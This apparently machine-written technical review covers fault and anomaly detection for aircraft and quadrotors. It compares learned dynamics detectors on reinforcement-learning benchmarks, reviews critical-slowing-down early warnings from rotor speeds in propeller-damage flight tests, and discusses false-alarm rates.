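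The flight recordings also show that moving the controls, which exposes faults, magnifies the model's errors. The bounds were about 0.62 millimetres apart most of the time, but during vigorous manoeuvres the gap fell to as little as 0.07 millimetres on a healthy actuator.

An oscillating surface is relatively easy to detect because the fault itself excites the system, and because a hydraulic actuator is a small system that its manufacturer can model accurately. The monitor compares a command with the position of a surface and does not measure the aircraft's response, so a wrong mass, an iced wing or a surface with a piece missing would not change its residual. Detecting those conditions requires a model of the whole aircraft in flight. Where the aerodynamic equations are too inaccurate for that, engineers can train the prediction model on data instead.

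## Detecting changed dynamics with learned models

A residual monitor can also use a trained network in place of the equations of motion, so engineers don't have to write down the aerodynamics. They record normal flights, cut the recordings into single control steps, and train the network to predict the next state from the current state and command. In flight, the monitor compares each prediction with what the sensors measure one step later. The less likely the measured transition is under the network's prediction, the higher the anomaly score.

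Take the aircraft from the aileron example, with roll acceleration ṗ = −2p + 10δ and a monitor running at 50 Hz. Over one step of 0.02 seconds, the roll rate goes from p to

p′ = 0.96p + 0.2δ

A network trained on varied flights of the healthy aircraft would come close to these two coefficients. If the ailerons then lose half their effectiveness, the true second coefficient falls to 0.1, and at δ = 0.1 the network's prediction is off by 0.01 rad/s, as a physical model's would be. The network is more useful where the equations are inaccurate, for example near the stall or where the propeller's wash hits the tail, but it can only learn what the recorded flights contain.

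If the controller used the ailerons only to oppose roll in every recorded flight, with δ = −Kp, the command would add no information beyond the roll rate. The network could then learn p′ = (0.96 − 0.2K)p, which omits the command, and still predict normal flight perfectly. But it would miss an aileron jam if the controller held the wings level with a standing command. The roll rate would be zero, the network would predict zero, and the score would stay low. A network that had learned the effect of the command would predict a roll, and the mismatch with the measured roll rate would reveal the jam. Training flights therefore need commands that vary independently of the motion, as in-flight estimation does.

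### Recurrent prediction and ensembles

Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* used a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings. This helps when the current readings leave out something like the wind, which few aircraft measure directly, because the aircraft's recent motion contains evidence of it. Danesh and Fern trained on 10,000 normal runs for each of seven simulated machines, then introduced a fault at a random point in each test run. Half of the fault types corrupted a sensor, and the other half changed the dynamics through wind, gravity or the machine's own parts.

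The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the fault is higher than a randomly chosen score from normal operation. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Removing the network's memory cells lowered its AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on a two-link pendulum and from 0.87 to 0.80 on a four-legged walker.

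Changed dynamics were harder to detect than faulty sensors on all seven machines. Averaged over the four prediction models tested, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed dynamics. A plausible physical explanation is that a sensor dropping to zero produces a jump that no healthy machine could make, whereas slightly stronger gravity changes each step very little.

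Danesh and Fern also predicted 10 and 20 steps ahead, which allowed the effect of a slow sensor drift to build up. But the monitor cannot score such a prediction until those steps have passed, and the longer predictions did not improve detection of changed dynamics. Around 10 per cent of normal steps raised false alarms, which would be about five per second at 50 Hz. They concluded that this rate needed to improve by orders of magnitude.

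Two years later, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) dropped the memory and added the command as an input. Their detector, PEDM, is an ensemble of five networks, like Danesh and Fern's. Each network is trained on a different random resample of the same normal data and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents randomness that more data would not remove, such as turbulence. Disagreement between the networks indicates where the data were sparse.

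At each step, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each of its five networks and measures how far each one lies from the state that actually followed. In the version that *OOD-RL-Bench* uses, the score is the smallest of these distances, so a high score means that none of the 1,000 samples came close. Using the smallest distance makes sense in turbulence, where many outcomes are normal. In an unfamiliar state, however, the networks disagree and their samples spread out, so a sample is more likely to land near the true outcome by chance. The score may then stay low in the conditions for which the controller has the least training.

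### Windows of readings and conformal guarantees

Nasvytis and colleagues objected that the usual test disturbances were independent from one step to the next, whereas real ones persist. A persistent disturbance may barely change any single transition, so a detector that scores one step at a time can miss it. Their alternative, DEXTER, calculates many statistics (peaks, autocorrelations, frequency content) from a window of one sensor's recent readings instead of making predictions. It passes these statistics to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each point is on its own. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits. DEXTER averages the scores from all sensors, and a version called DEXTER+C also accumulates them over time. Nasvytis and colleagues report that DEXTER detected persistent disturbances that PEDM and other leading detectors missed.

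DEXTER calculates 794 statistics per window, according to Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, who cut the number to two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of squared differences between the latest reading and the others in the window, and s and σ are scaling constants. When readings are steady, d is small and k is close to s. After a sudden change, k drops. Aljaafari and colleagues report about 600 times less computation and an average accuracy gain of about five percentage points over strong alternatives. If these results hold, most of the 794 statistics added little on these benchmarks.

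Neither method is well suited to detecting a weakened aileron. Both process each sensor separately, so a gentle roll caused by a weak aileron looks the same as one the controller commanded. Adding the command as another series would not help, because the fault changes the relation between command and response, and no single forest receives both. The average aileron command would reflect the steady correction for a jam, but an uneven fuel load would also shift that average.

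In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) went back to modelling transitions. They trained an ensemble of conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a short code and then reconstruct it, given the previous state. The reconstruction error is larger for transitions that were rare in training, so it serves as the score. They set the threshold by ranking the errors on separate normal runs, a technique called conformal calibration. They report improvements of up to 17 per cent over earlier detectors.

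Prashant and colleagues describe the result as a guaranteed rate of true detections, which seems too strong. The calibration runs contain only normal transitions, so they can bound how often a normal transition crosses the threshold, but not how often a fault does. A fault that changes each step only slightly may never cross it.

### Fifteen detectors compared

Mittag and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of these methods. They tested fifteen detectors, including PEDM and both versions of DEXTER but not DEEDEE or Prashant and colleagues' autoencoders. The six simulated environments were a lunar lander, a two-link pendulum, three walking or running machines and the video game Breakout. In each environment, they trained ten controllers independently and repeated the procedure for each one, using 30 normal runs to fit the detectors and 60 more for calibration, setting thresholds and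 testing.

They also fixed the severity of each fault without looking at any detector's scores. They measured how much a fault altered the run and defined five levels, from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent of the largest achievable effect. They could grade only four of the nine fault types this way in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a shift in the whole pattern of readings, and a stuck actuator. The main results come from these four.

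Mittag and colleagues' own detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), uses two small networks. The forward network predicts the change of state from s to s′ under command a. The backward network starts from s′ and the same command and predicts the step back to s. By treating the prediction errors as Gaussian, ACTI obtains a log-likelihood from each network and subtracts one from the other:

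i = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a)

The subtraction is meant to account for transitions, such as a touchdown, that are hard to predict even on a healthy machine. If they are equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty cancels and only what is abnormal remains. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations i lies from its usual value at that point in a run, and averages the last 20 results.

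| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) | Scoring time (µs per transition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| ACTI with occupancy score | 0.957 | 0.130 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| ACTI without commands | 0.949 | 0.150 | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 | 222 |
| Single forward network | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.206 | 46.4 | 18,439 |
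| Occupancy score alone | 0.862 | 0.350 | 59.9 | 0.3 |

The false-positive rate is the share of healthy steps that exceed the threshold when it is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the steps after a fault. It was 12.8 per cent for ACTI and 22 per cent for PEDM. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827.

### What the forward-only result means

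ACTI did not need the subtraction it is named for. Mittag and colleagues also tested a forward-only version with the same network size, calibration and averaging. Its AUROC was not significantly different from the full version's, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. It also had a slightly but significantly higher area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged steps are real faults. They recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that the subtraction did not help because calibrating each point in the run had already removed most of the shared difficulty, and because both networks had learned from the same transitions and so made correlated errors.

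Most of the benefit came from averaging. For faults of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. That gain of 0.040 is almost equal to ACTI's overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM. As Mittag and colleagues describe it, PEDM scored each transition separately, so adding the same averaging might well close much of the gap. In the table, a single forward network nearly matched the ensemble with about 1/350 of the computation, which suggests that the ensemble adds little.

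Averaging could help even more if the scores kept the sign of the error. PEDM and ACTI both use squared errors. In the aileron example, halving the aileron's effectiveness at δ = 0.025 shifts the residual by half a standard deviation. Over 20 independent samples, this raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.25, but noise alone moves that average by about 0.32, so the shift is hard to see. The average signed error moves by 0.5, with noise of only 0.22. The cumulative sums used with physical models keep the sign. The advantage of squaring is that the designer does not need to know in which direction a fault will push the residual.

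Including the command raised AUROC by 0.010 and shortened the delay by about six steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute the small gain to controllers that nearly always chose the same command in the same state, so the command gave the network little information beyond the state. This is another form of the δ = −Kp problem. An average over four fault types may also hide cases where the command is essential, such as an aircraft flying level with a jammed aileron.

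The 127-fold difference in scoring speed matters less than it seems to. A controller running at 50 Hz has 20 milliseconds per step, and PEDM's 222 microseconds is about 1 per cent of that. DEXTER's median of 18 milliseconds would take up almost the whole step. These times come from scoring complete recordings, and every method would probably be slower when scoring one transition at a time on a flight computer.

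The delays should also be read with care, because nearly all the thresholds were set so that 5 per cent of healthy steps exceeded them. A detector that produced independent random scores would cross such a threshold after 20 steps on average, with or without a fault. Delays of 11 or 12 steps are only moderately better, although the averages are raised by runs with no alarm, for which the delay was counted to the end of the run. An aircraft could not tolerate a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and a much higher threshold would lengthen the delays and might change the ranking of the detectors.

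### Scores that rise on healthy runs

A detector's score can change during a fault-free run. Prediction errors often grow towards the end, when a lander touches down or a walking machine makes contact with the ground in a new way. If researchers introduce a fault a third of the way through and compare the scores before and after, this ordinary rise looks like a response to the fault.

Mittag and colleagues measured the effect by taking healthy runs and labelling the last two-thirds of each as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to detect the nonexistent fault. *OOD-RL-Bench* introduced matched-time evaluation to correct for this. Each faulty run is paired with a healthy run that has the same random seed, and their scores are compared only at the same time step, so a rise common to both runs no longer counts as detection.

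The correction lowered the AUROC of a detector based on how quickly neighbouring trajectories diverge from 0.90 to 0.54 on the lunar lander. The benefit of including the command shrank from 0.09 in an early test, which used one controller and no matching, to 0.010. The results of Danesh and Fern and of Haider and colleagues came from comparisons within a run. Their random fault times reduce the problem but don't remove it, since later steps are still more likely to come after the fault, so their AUROC figures may be too high.

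Flight testing has the same problem. The model's prediction errors will probably rise on approach even in a healthy aircraft, as it extends its flaps, slows down and enters ground effect. If a test team introduces faults in cruise and then lands, a monitor could score well by detecting the landing rather than the faults. The team can't repeat the flight without the fault in exactly the same gusts, but it can compare each faulty approach with healthy approaches at similar weights and in similar wind.

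After a live fault, the two matched runs drift apart, so the score reflects the fault's consequences as well as the fault itself. In *OOD-RL-Bench*'s lunar lander test, the best detector of a stuck actuator, with an AUROC of 0.919, was a density estimate that used neither commands nor predictions. It can only have responded to the unusual states that the lander reached because of the fault. On an aircraft, such a detector might not raise the alarm until control is already lost. A late alarm barely lowers an AUROC computed over the whole period after a fault, so AUROC needs to be read together with the detection delay.

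### Predictable transitions in unfamiliar states

A transition score can fail to flag a healthy aircraft that a gust has rolled inverted, because a network that has learned the physics well enough to extrapolate can still predict the aircraft's transitions.

An occupancy score is meant to fill this gap. It ignores what happens next and measures how far the current state and command lie from those in normal operation:

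D = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here x contains the state and the command, μ is their average in normal runs, and Σ is their covariance. If bank angle normally has a standard deviation of 15 degrees, inverted flight is 12 standard deviations from level and scores 144 on that variable alone. Because the score uses the covariance, it also rises for unusual combinations of values. In steady flight, for instance, a higher speed goes with a lower angle of attack. If the correlation between them is −0.9, a state one standard deviation above average in speed and one below in angle of attack scores about 1. A state one standard deviation above average in both scores 20, although separate limits on each variable would accept both states.

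In Mittag and colleagues' tests, the occupancy score alone ranked tenth of fifteen. Combining it with ACTI in equal parts lowered overall AUROC by 0.001 and added nearly five steps of delay. On the pendulum, however, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.951 for ACTI alone.

That result is weak evidence about inverted flight, because none of the four common faults puts a healthy machine into an unfamiliar state without changing its dynamics. Three of them only corrupt the recorded readings, and the fourth changes how the machine responds to commands. A fairer test would start the healthy lander tumbling, or upset it with a single push, and then score the steps that follow.

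Keeping the two scores separate would also be better than averaging them. A high occupancy score with a low transition score suggests that the aircraft is sound but in an unfamiliar attitude, so a conventional recovery controller with a model of the healthy aircraft should work. The reverse pattern suggests that the aircraft itself has changed, so the recovery controller's model may be wrong too. Prashant and colleagues' reconstruction error is meant to respond to both conditions, which simplifies the alarm but doesn't show which condition triggered it.

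### From simulated tasks to aircraft

Of these tasks, the lunar lander most resembles flight, but only loosely. It moves in two dimensions, has four possible commands and generates no lift. The simulator reports its state exactly, whereas an aircraft has to estimate its state from noisy sensors, and the wind and its weight may be unknown. Mittag and colleagues say that the faults they tested begin abruptly and that their tests cover neither hardware degradation nor compound faults, so the results don't show how the method handles one actuator failure that causes another.

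The headline results also reflect sensor faults more than vehicle damage. Three of the four common faults were edits to stored recordings, so the controller never reacted to them. A sudden change in the effect of mass, friction or actuator gain more closely resembles aircraft damage, but this fault could not be graded on any of the three walking and running machines, partly because severe versions made the simulation numerically unstable. ACTI's AUROC for this fault was 0.96 on the pendulum but 0.81 on the lunar lander. When the change applied only to certain commands, ACTI's AUROC on the pendulum fell to 0.63, and no detector scored above 0.65.

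Results for one detector can also vary considerably between tests. For the same kind of sudden change on the lunar lander, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 in *OOD-RL-Bench*, which used one controller and one setting, and 0.790 in Mittag and colleagues' tests, which used ten controllers and five severities. The weaker faults probably account for much of the difference. An aircraft manufacturer would need the figures for the smallest fault that would endanger its aircraft, which an average over severities does not provide.

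Calibration is harder to transfer to aircraft than the networks are. ACTI compares each score with the usual score at the same step of a run. For faults of medium severity, this raised the alarm 16 steps earlier than a single calibration for the whole run. It works because every simulated run follows much the same timetable, whereas ten minutes into a flight, one aircraft may be climbing and another descending. An aircraft monitor would have to calibrate by something like airspeed, flap setting and phase of flight instead of by time step, and it would need enough normal data for each combination.

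Thirty runs of 500 or 1,000 steps correspond to only five to ten minutes of flying at 50 Hz, and those runs repeat one task in nearly constant conditions. A network trained on ten calm minutes would flag the first rough weather as a fault, so the training flights have to include strong gusts, hard turns and every permitted loading. The monitor's own trained envelope should be wider than the controller's, or the monitor will fail in the same conditions.

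Engineers could fill gaps in the flight data with simulated flights, but the monitor might then learn the simulator's errors. If the simulator has the wrong mass, for example, the real aircraft will look damaged to the monitor from its first flight. Combining a physical model with a small network that learns only the physical model's error would require less data, and engineers could still check the physical model's mass and balance directly.

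Some evidence comes from real vehicles. Keipour and colleagues used a learned model in their flight tests, though only a simple linear one. Learning Introspective Control (LINC), a programme run by the U.S. defence research agency DARPA, compares onboard measurements with a learned model of the vehicle and has included trials on boats. Boats are easier to start with than fixed-wing aircraft because a boat can usually stop its engine and float while the software identifies what has changed, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying with whatever control it has left.

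Among these methods, the forward-only detector is probably the best starting point for an aircraft today. It uses one small network that takes the command as an input, and its score is calibrated for the flight condition and averaged over a fraction of a second. It needs little enough computation to run beside a physical model, and a disagreement between the two would be worth investigating. But like every detector that scores the aircraft's motion, it cannot respond until a fault has changed that motion. A failing motor or actuator may show signs of trouble earlier in its own speed, current or command activity.

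## Early warning from rotor speeds and control activity

When a controller corrects for a worn propeller, a monitor that tracks only the aircraft's path may miss the wear. The corrections still appear in the rotor speeds, and their pattern changes as the control loop approaches instability. A statistic from ecology can detect that change without a model of the aircraft. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested it on small quadrotors.

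### Critical slowing down

When a gust disturbs a stable aircraft, the disturbance dies away as the controller corrects it. In a linear model, the disturbance is a sum of components that each change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of the closed loop, meaning the aircraft and its controller together. A component decays if the real part of its λ is negative and grows if it is positive. In a stable loop, the dominant eigenvalue is the one whose real part is closest to zero, and its component decays most slowly. As wear or damage brings the loop closer to instability, this real part approaches zero and recovery takes longer. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and use it to look for ecosystems close to collapse.

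Slow recovery also makes successive measurements more alike. In the aileron example, ṗ = −2p + 10δ. A controller that opposes roll by setting δ = −0.8p makes the loop ṗ = −10p, so λ is −10 per second. At 50 Hz, each roll rate is e^(−0.2), or 0.82, times the one before. If the ailerons lose half their effectiveness, λ becomes −6 and the ratio rises to 0.89. When random gusts keep disturbing the aircraft, this ratio equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a signal and the same signal one sample earlier. It approaches 1 as λ approaches zero. The variance of the roll rate also rises, by a little over half in this example, but it depends directly on gust strength too.

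Real control loops often become unstable because of delay. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), the preprint of the main Delft study, gives the example of a mass on a spring with a slow actuator. The controller pushes against any displacement with gain K. The loop becomes unstable above K = 4.59, because the push arrives so late that it adds to the swing. Solving the preprint's equations shows that disturbances die out more slowly as K approaches this threshold. The slowest component of a disturbance takes 2.7 seconds to shrink to about a third of its size at K = 0.5, and 11.6 seconds at K = 3.

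A loop close to this kind of instability oscillates, which changes how the lag-1 autocorrelation behaves. For a lightly damped oscillation at frequency f, sampled at Fs, it approaches cos(2πf/Fs) instead of 1. A 20 Hz oscillation gives 0.97 when sampled at 500 Hz but −0.81 when sampled at 50 Hz, so at the lower rate the autocorrelation would fall as the danger grew. The monitor therefore has to sample much faster than the oscillation it is meant to detect.

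### From rotor speeds to a warning signal

Rotor speeds are a good signal to use because they reflect both the controller's commands and the motors' response to them. The monitor first removes the slow part of each rotor's speed ω by subtracting the average of the last D samples, which leaves a rapidly varying signal y. It then calculates the lag-1 autocorrelation of y over the last W samples:

r₁ = Σ(y_k − ȳ)(y_(k−1) − ȳ) / Σ(y_k − ȳ)²

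Here ȳ is the average of y in the window. The window moves forward one sample at a time, and the monitor compares each new r₁ with its usual values in healthy flight.

The settings matter, because a poor choice can hide an approaching instability. In September 2026, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, proposed two rules:

D ≤ Fs/(4Fm) and W ≥ 8D

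Fm is the frequency that separates ordinary control from the faster activity in which instability tends to start. When D is at its upper limit, D samples cover a quarter of a cycle at Fm, and 8D samples cover two cycles. For the quadrotor, Fm was set at about 20 Hz because the motors follow commands less and less well above 10 Hz. At a sampling rate of 500 Hz, D can be at most 6.25, so the average covers D = 6 samples (12 milliseconds) and the window covers W = 48 samples (96 milliseconds).

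A 48-sample window gives a fast but noisy estimate of autocorrelation. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error is about √(0.75/48), or 0.13. The monitor can detect small changes only by combining many windows.

### 247 flights with cut propeller blades

Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues ran the largest test, published in *PNAS* in July 2026 as *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*. They cut the blade tips of one propeller at a time on an autonomous quadrotor weighing just under 500 grams. It hovered, flew circles and moved between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. Of the 247 flights, each about a minute long, 50 were with healthy propellers, 105 with 10 per cent damage and 92 with 15 per cent.

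At about 30 per cent damage, the quadrotor consistently had flyaways, in which the rotor speeds oscillate violently and the aircraft climbs out of control. At 15 per cent, it lost control only occasionally, during demanding flying. At 10 per cent, it followed nearly the same path as a healthy quadrotor, so the damage was not apparent from its path.

For every flight, they took the median autocorrelation of each rotor, using D = 3 and W = 300. They then calculated the probability that a median from a damaged quadrotor is higher than one from a healthy quadrotor (the probability of superiority, equivalent to AUROC). It was 0.59 at 10 per cent damage, too low to support an alarm on its own, and 0.76 at 15 per cent.

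The shifts behind these figures are small, about 0.006 at 10 per cent damage and 0.027 at 15 per cent. A single window of 300 samples has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Even if nothing else varied between flights, the larger shift would take about eight seconds of data to reach two standard errors, and the smaller one nearly three minutes. These delays make the method better suited to checking for gradual wear than to raising an emergency alarm.

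The results may understate the method's sensitivity, because they pool all four rotors although most of the increase came from the damaged one. They also exclude flights that ended in a crash, which include some of the most unstable. The confidence intervals (0.54 to 0.63 and 0.72 to 0.80) are probably too narrow, because they treat the four rotors as independent although a single controller drives them all.

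Wind from a fan also raised the autocorrelation, which made 10 per cent damage hard to distinguish from the effect of the wind, though 15 per cent damage remained visible. Damage to a rear rotor raised the autocorrelation more than damage to a front one. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the battery, which sits towards the back and makes the rear rotors work harder.

How much damage an aircraft tolerates also depends on its controller. A similar quadrotor running different software, Betaflight, could still hover with 55 per cent damage. The first quadrotor's software, INDIFlight, relies more on accelerometers, and it overcorrects when vibration from a cut propeller disturbs their readings. This suggests that engineers would have to record a new healthy baseline each time they retrain a learned controller, because the new network may have a different stability margin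 on the same airframe.

### The September follow-up

In flight, nobody knows exactly how close a damaged quadrotor is to instability, so Van Beers, Kim and colleagues began with simulations in which they could set this directly. In one, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and a multiplier strengthens the torque that tips the pole over. They ran 100 noisy simulations for each value of the multiplier.

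| Torque multiplier | Runs in which the pole fell | Average angle error (rad) | Median autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0029 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.0028 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.0103 | 0.83 |
| 3.0 | 98 | 0.544 | – |

At a multiplier of 2.0, the controller held the pole as accurately as at 0.5, but the autocorrelation had already risen, giving a warning before the error increased.

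They then simulated a quadrotor with one weakened rotor. It hovered stably even when that rotor had lost 90 per cent of its effectiveness. But with an 80 per cent loss it lost control in every figure-of-eight flight, and at 90 per cent it also lost control in every climbing spiral. The autocorrelation in hover rose with the severity of the loss, so hovering gave some warning that the quadrotor would lose control in harder manoeuvres.

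The real quadrotor was much less tolerant than the simulated one. With a 21.5 per cent loss of effectiveness at one rotor, three of five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash, and the other two had repeated flyaways. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues expected this because the simulation left out the vibration of cut blades. The simulated motors may also have been too capable, since a rotor that has lost 90 per cent of its effectiveness has to spin about 3.2 times as fast to produce the same thrust, and the published motor equation includes no maximum speed. An alarm threshold tuned in this simulator would be unsafe on the real aircraft.

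In hover, the autocorrelation was clearly higher with a 21.5 per cent loss than with healthy propellers, but a loss of about 14.5 per cent made no visible difference. When the quadrotor with the smaller loss flew the figure of eight, it followed the path well and its autocorrelation rose. A normal reading in hover therefore does not guarantee that the next hard turn will be safe. With only five flights for each combination, it is also unclear how large a loss must be to be detectable in hover.

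The increase in the affected rotor's speed, a much simpler signal, did reveal the smaller loss in hover, and the team used it to estimate the damage. If thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, a 14.5 per cent loss requires the rotor to spin about 8 per cent faster. The autocorrelation cannot show this steady increase because the monitor subtracts the average first.

### Forecasting the moment of loss

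van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, tried to estimate how much time remains. Their data include 91 real losses of control on four quadrotors. In 83 of these, the quadrotor was spinning in yaw at up to 2,000 degrees per second, and the lag of its motors turned the spin into growing roll and pitch oscillations.

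Their forecaster runs several copies of one detector on windows of different lengths, for example 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. Each copy classifies the recent autocorrelations as closer to healthy flight or to the approach to instability. As the loop deteriorates, abnormal values fill the shortest window first. When the 0.3-second detector triggers, the 1.5-second one should follow about 1.2 seconds later if the trend continues. The timing of the middle detector's trigger shows whether the trend is speeding up, and if it is, the forecaster shortens its estimate.

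The forecasts came up to 0.9 seconds before the loss, and on the smallest quadrotor the average warning was about 0.44 seconds. On a larger one, the forecaster detected all 34 losses but raised false alarms in two of 11 healthy flights. It did just as well when it used the assumption that autocorrelation lies between 0.9 and 1 near instability instead of data from real losses. This is useful in practice because few operators can crash aircraft to collect training data.

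The forecaster also detected all eight flyaways on two other quadrotors with the same alarm threshold. Its time estimates did not transfer as well. On one of these quadrotors, the average error was about three seconds, several times the longest useful warning.

### Near instability or outside the trained envelope

An aircraft can be close to instability without having left the trained envelope. In another simulation by van Beers, Kim and colleagues, the cart under the pole became lighter, which made the pole fall faster. The controller's internal model always had the correct mass. With a 2-kilogram cart, the autocorrelation was 0.71 and no pole fell. With a 0.2-kilogram cart, it was 0.79 and one pole in 100 fell. With a 0.1-kilogram cart, every pole fell, on average within 0.6 seconds. A learned controller trained on light carts could have the same problem. Every state and vehicle property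 would be familiar, and a monitor that compares predicted with measured motion would detect little error, but the control loop would have almost no stability margin.

This also happened in flight to one of the quadrotors in the forecasting study. It had no fault, but its frame resonated with its controller, and it had flyaways in four of five outdoor flights.

A loss of actuator effectiveness can also speed up recovery, as it does for the mass on a spring. If the controller has a gain of 3 and the actuator loses half its effectiveness, the loop behaves as if the gain were 1.5, which is further from the limit of 4.59. The slowest component of a disturbance then shrinks to a third in 4.6 seconds instead of 11.6. If the controller trained only with a healthy actuator, the system has left the trained envelope, yet the autocorrelation would probably fall, which would look like an improvement.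 The same loss slowed recovery in the aileron example, so the direction of the change depends on the loop, and a monitor for departure from the trained envelope also needs a model-based residual.

### Faults and instabilities that give no warning

Critical slowing down occurs only if the loop approaches instability gradually or in steps. A propeller that breaks off, or a control surface that suddenly jams hard over, can put the aircraft past the stability limit before there is any slowing to measure. The method also needs a baseline recorded while the aircraft is healthy. If the aircraft is already close to instability at that point, the statistic may not rise visibly before the aircraft loses control.

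Slow instabilities are hard to detect because subtracting the average removes most of their motion. A fixed-wing aircraft, for example, has a slow mode called the phugoid, in which it trades speed for height and back again. A textbook formula gives a period of 9.5 seconds at the CZ-150's nominal speed of 21 metres per second. With D = 6 at 500 Hz, only about 0.3 per cent of the phugoid's amplitude remains after the subtraction, and the 96-millisecond window covers 1 per cent of a cycle. Lowering Fm to 0.1 Hz would solve this, but the two rules then give D = 1,250 and W = 10,000, a window of 20 seconds.

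The manoeuvre affects the autocorrelation even when the aircraft has not changed. In simulation, the same pole, cart and controller gave a value of 0.74 when the cart started ten centimetres from its target and 0.71 when it started on target. Halving the cart's mass raised the value only slightly more, from 0.71 to 0.75. A monitor should therefore compare hover with hover and turns with similar turns, just as engineers can calibrate a detector based on a learned model separately for each flight condition.

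All the real aircraft in these studies were quadrotors weighing 56 to 510 grams and flown by conventional controllers, and in the damage experiments only one rotor was damaged at a time. Fixed-wing aircraft have slower dynamics, and many have servos that don't report their position, so a monitor would have only the commands to use. A neural network's commands may also contain rapid changes unrelated to stability, so the healthy range could be wider. Existing flight logs from a learned controller would be an easy place to start testing these differences.

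### Saturation and phase lag

An actuator saturates when it reaches the limit of its travel or speed. It then cannot respond to a larger command, so the controller loses its influence in that direction. Suppose a quadrotor hovers with its rotors at 60 per cent of their maximum speed. At full speed, a healthy rotor produces 2.8 times its hover thrust. If a rotor loses half its effectiveness, it has to spin at 85 per cent of maximum speed to hover and can reach only 1.4 times its hover thrust. A monitor can track this shrinking thrust reserve long before it reaches zero, using only the measured rotor speeds and the known maximum speed.

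Several Delft projects use this idea. *A novel metric for detecting quadrotor loss-of-control* (van Beers, Solanki and de Visser, 2024) bases its measure of loss of control on what the actuators can still do. A thesis, *Quadrotor loss of control prediction after single rotor failure*, uses saturation to predict a second loss of control in a quadrotor that has already lost a rotor.

Saturation can also reveal faults that autocorrelation misses. If an aileron jams at half travel and the controller holds the opposite command to keep the wings level, that constant command uses up half the range on that side. The autocorrelation of the commands may still look normal, because calculating it subtracts the average and so removes the constant. But a hard climb can also saturate healthy rotors, so the monitor should check how long saturation lasts and whether the manoeuvre explains it.

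Phase lag is the delay between a command and the actuator's response, expressed as a fraction of a cycle. For a motor with time constant τ, it is arctan(2πfτ) at frequency f. The simulated quadrotor's motors have a time constant of 17 milliseconds, which gives a lag of 47 degrees at 10 Hz. Doubling the time constant would increase the lag to 65 degrees. Those extra 18 degrees reduce the loop's phase margin, the additional lag it can tolerate before becoming unstable. To measure the lag, the monitor shifts the recorded command in time until it best matches the measured rotor speed.

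A small extra lag that is harmless alone can still contribute to instability. In an example from *Early warning signals for loss of control*, a loop stays stable with either a slightly slow actuator or a resonating sensor, but becomes unstable with both. *Loss-of-Control Detection of a Quadrotor Using Critical Slowing Down Theory* (Chung, 2024) combines phase lag with measures of slowing down in a single score, using only gyroscope and rotor-speed data. Chung reports earlier and more reliable detection than previous studies, both in a free-flight yaw spin and in roll tests on a gimbal.

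Lag can also increase with the size of a movement. A servo that swings a surface 10 degrees either way once per second has to reach 63 degrees per second. If its limit is 40 degrees per second, it will fall behind, although it can follow 5-degree swings at the same frequency. Lag measured in smooth flight can therefore underestimate the lag during the large corrections that a damaged aircraft needs.

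## Setting the alarm threshold and the time available to act

A monitor running at 50 Hz checks for an alarm condition 180,000 times an hour. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor raises 18 false alarms an hour. One false alarm per 1,000 hours requires a chance per check of about 5.6 in a billion, assuming the noise in each sample is independent.

### Benchmark scores and false alarms per hour

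Published results are nowhere near that rate. Even ACTI's false-positive rate of 12.8 per cent would flag about 23,000 healthy samples an hour.

Results from real flights look no better. In *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, Khushivant (2026) applied statistical tests from particle physics to vibration data from 18 flights of a six-rotor drone, 12 of them with a damaged blade. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.862. When set to catch 95 per cent of the data windows recorded with a damaged blade, it also flagged 69.4 per cent of the healthy ones. At 80 per cent detection it flagged 20.4 per cent of the healthy windows, which Khushivant considers acceptable for a monitoring system. A new window starts about every two-thirds of a second, so a healthy aircraft would produce roughly 1,100 false flags an hour. That could be tolerable for a maintenance log, but an aircraft can't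 change controllers that often. Khushivant also reports catching 81 to 93 per cent of the damage at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

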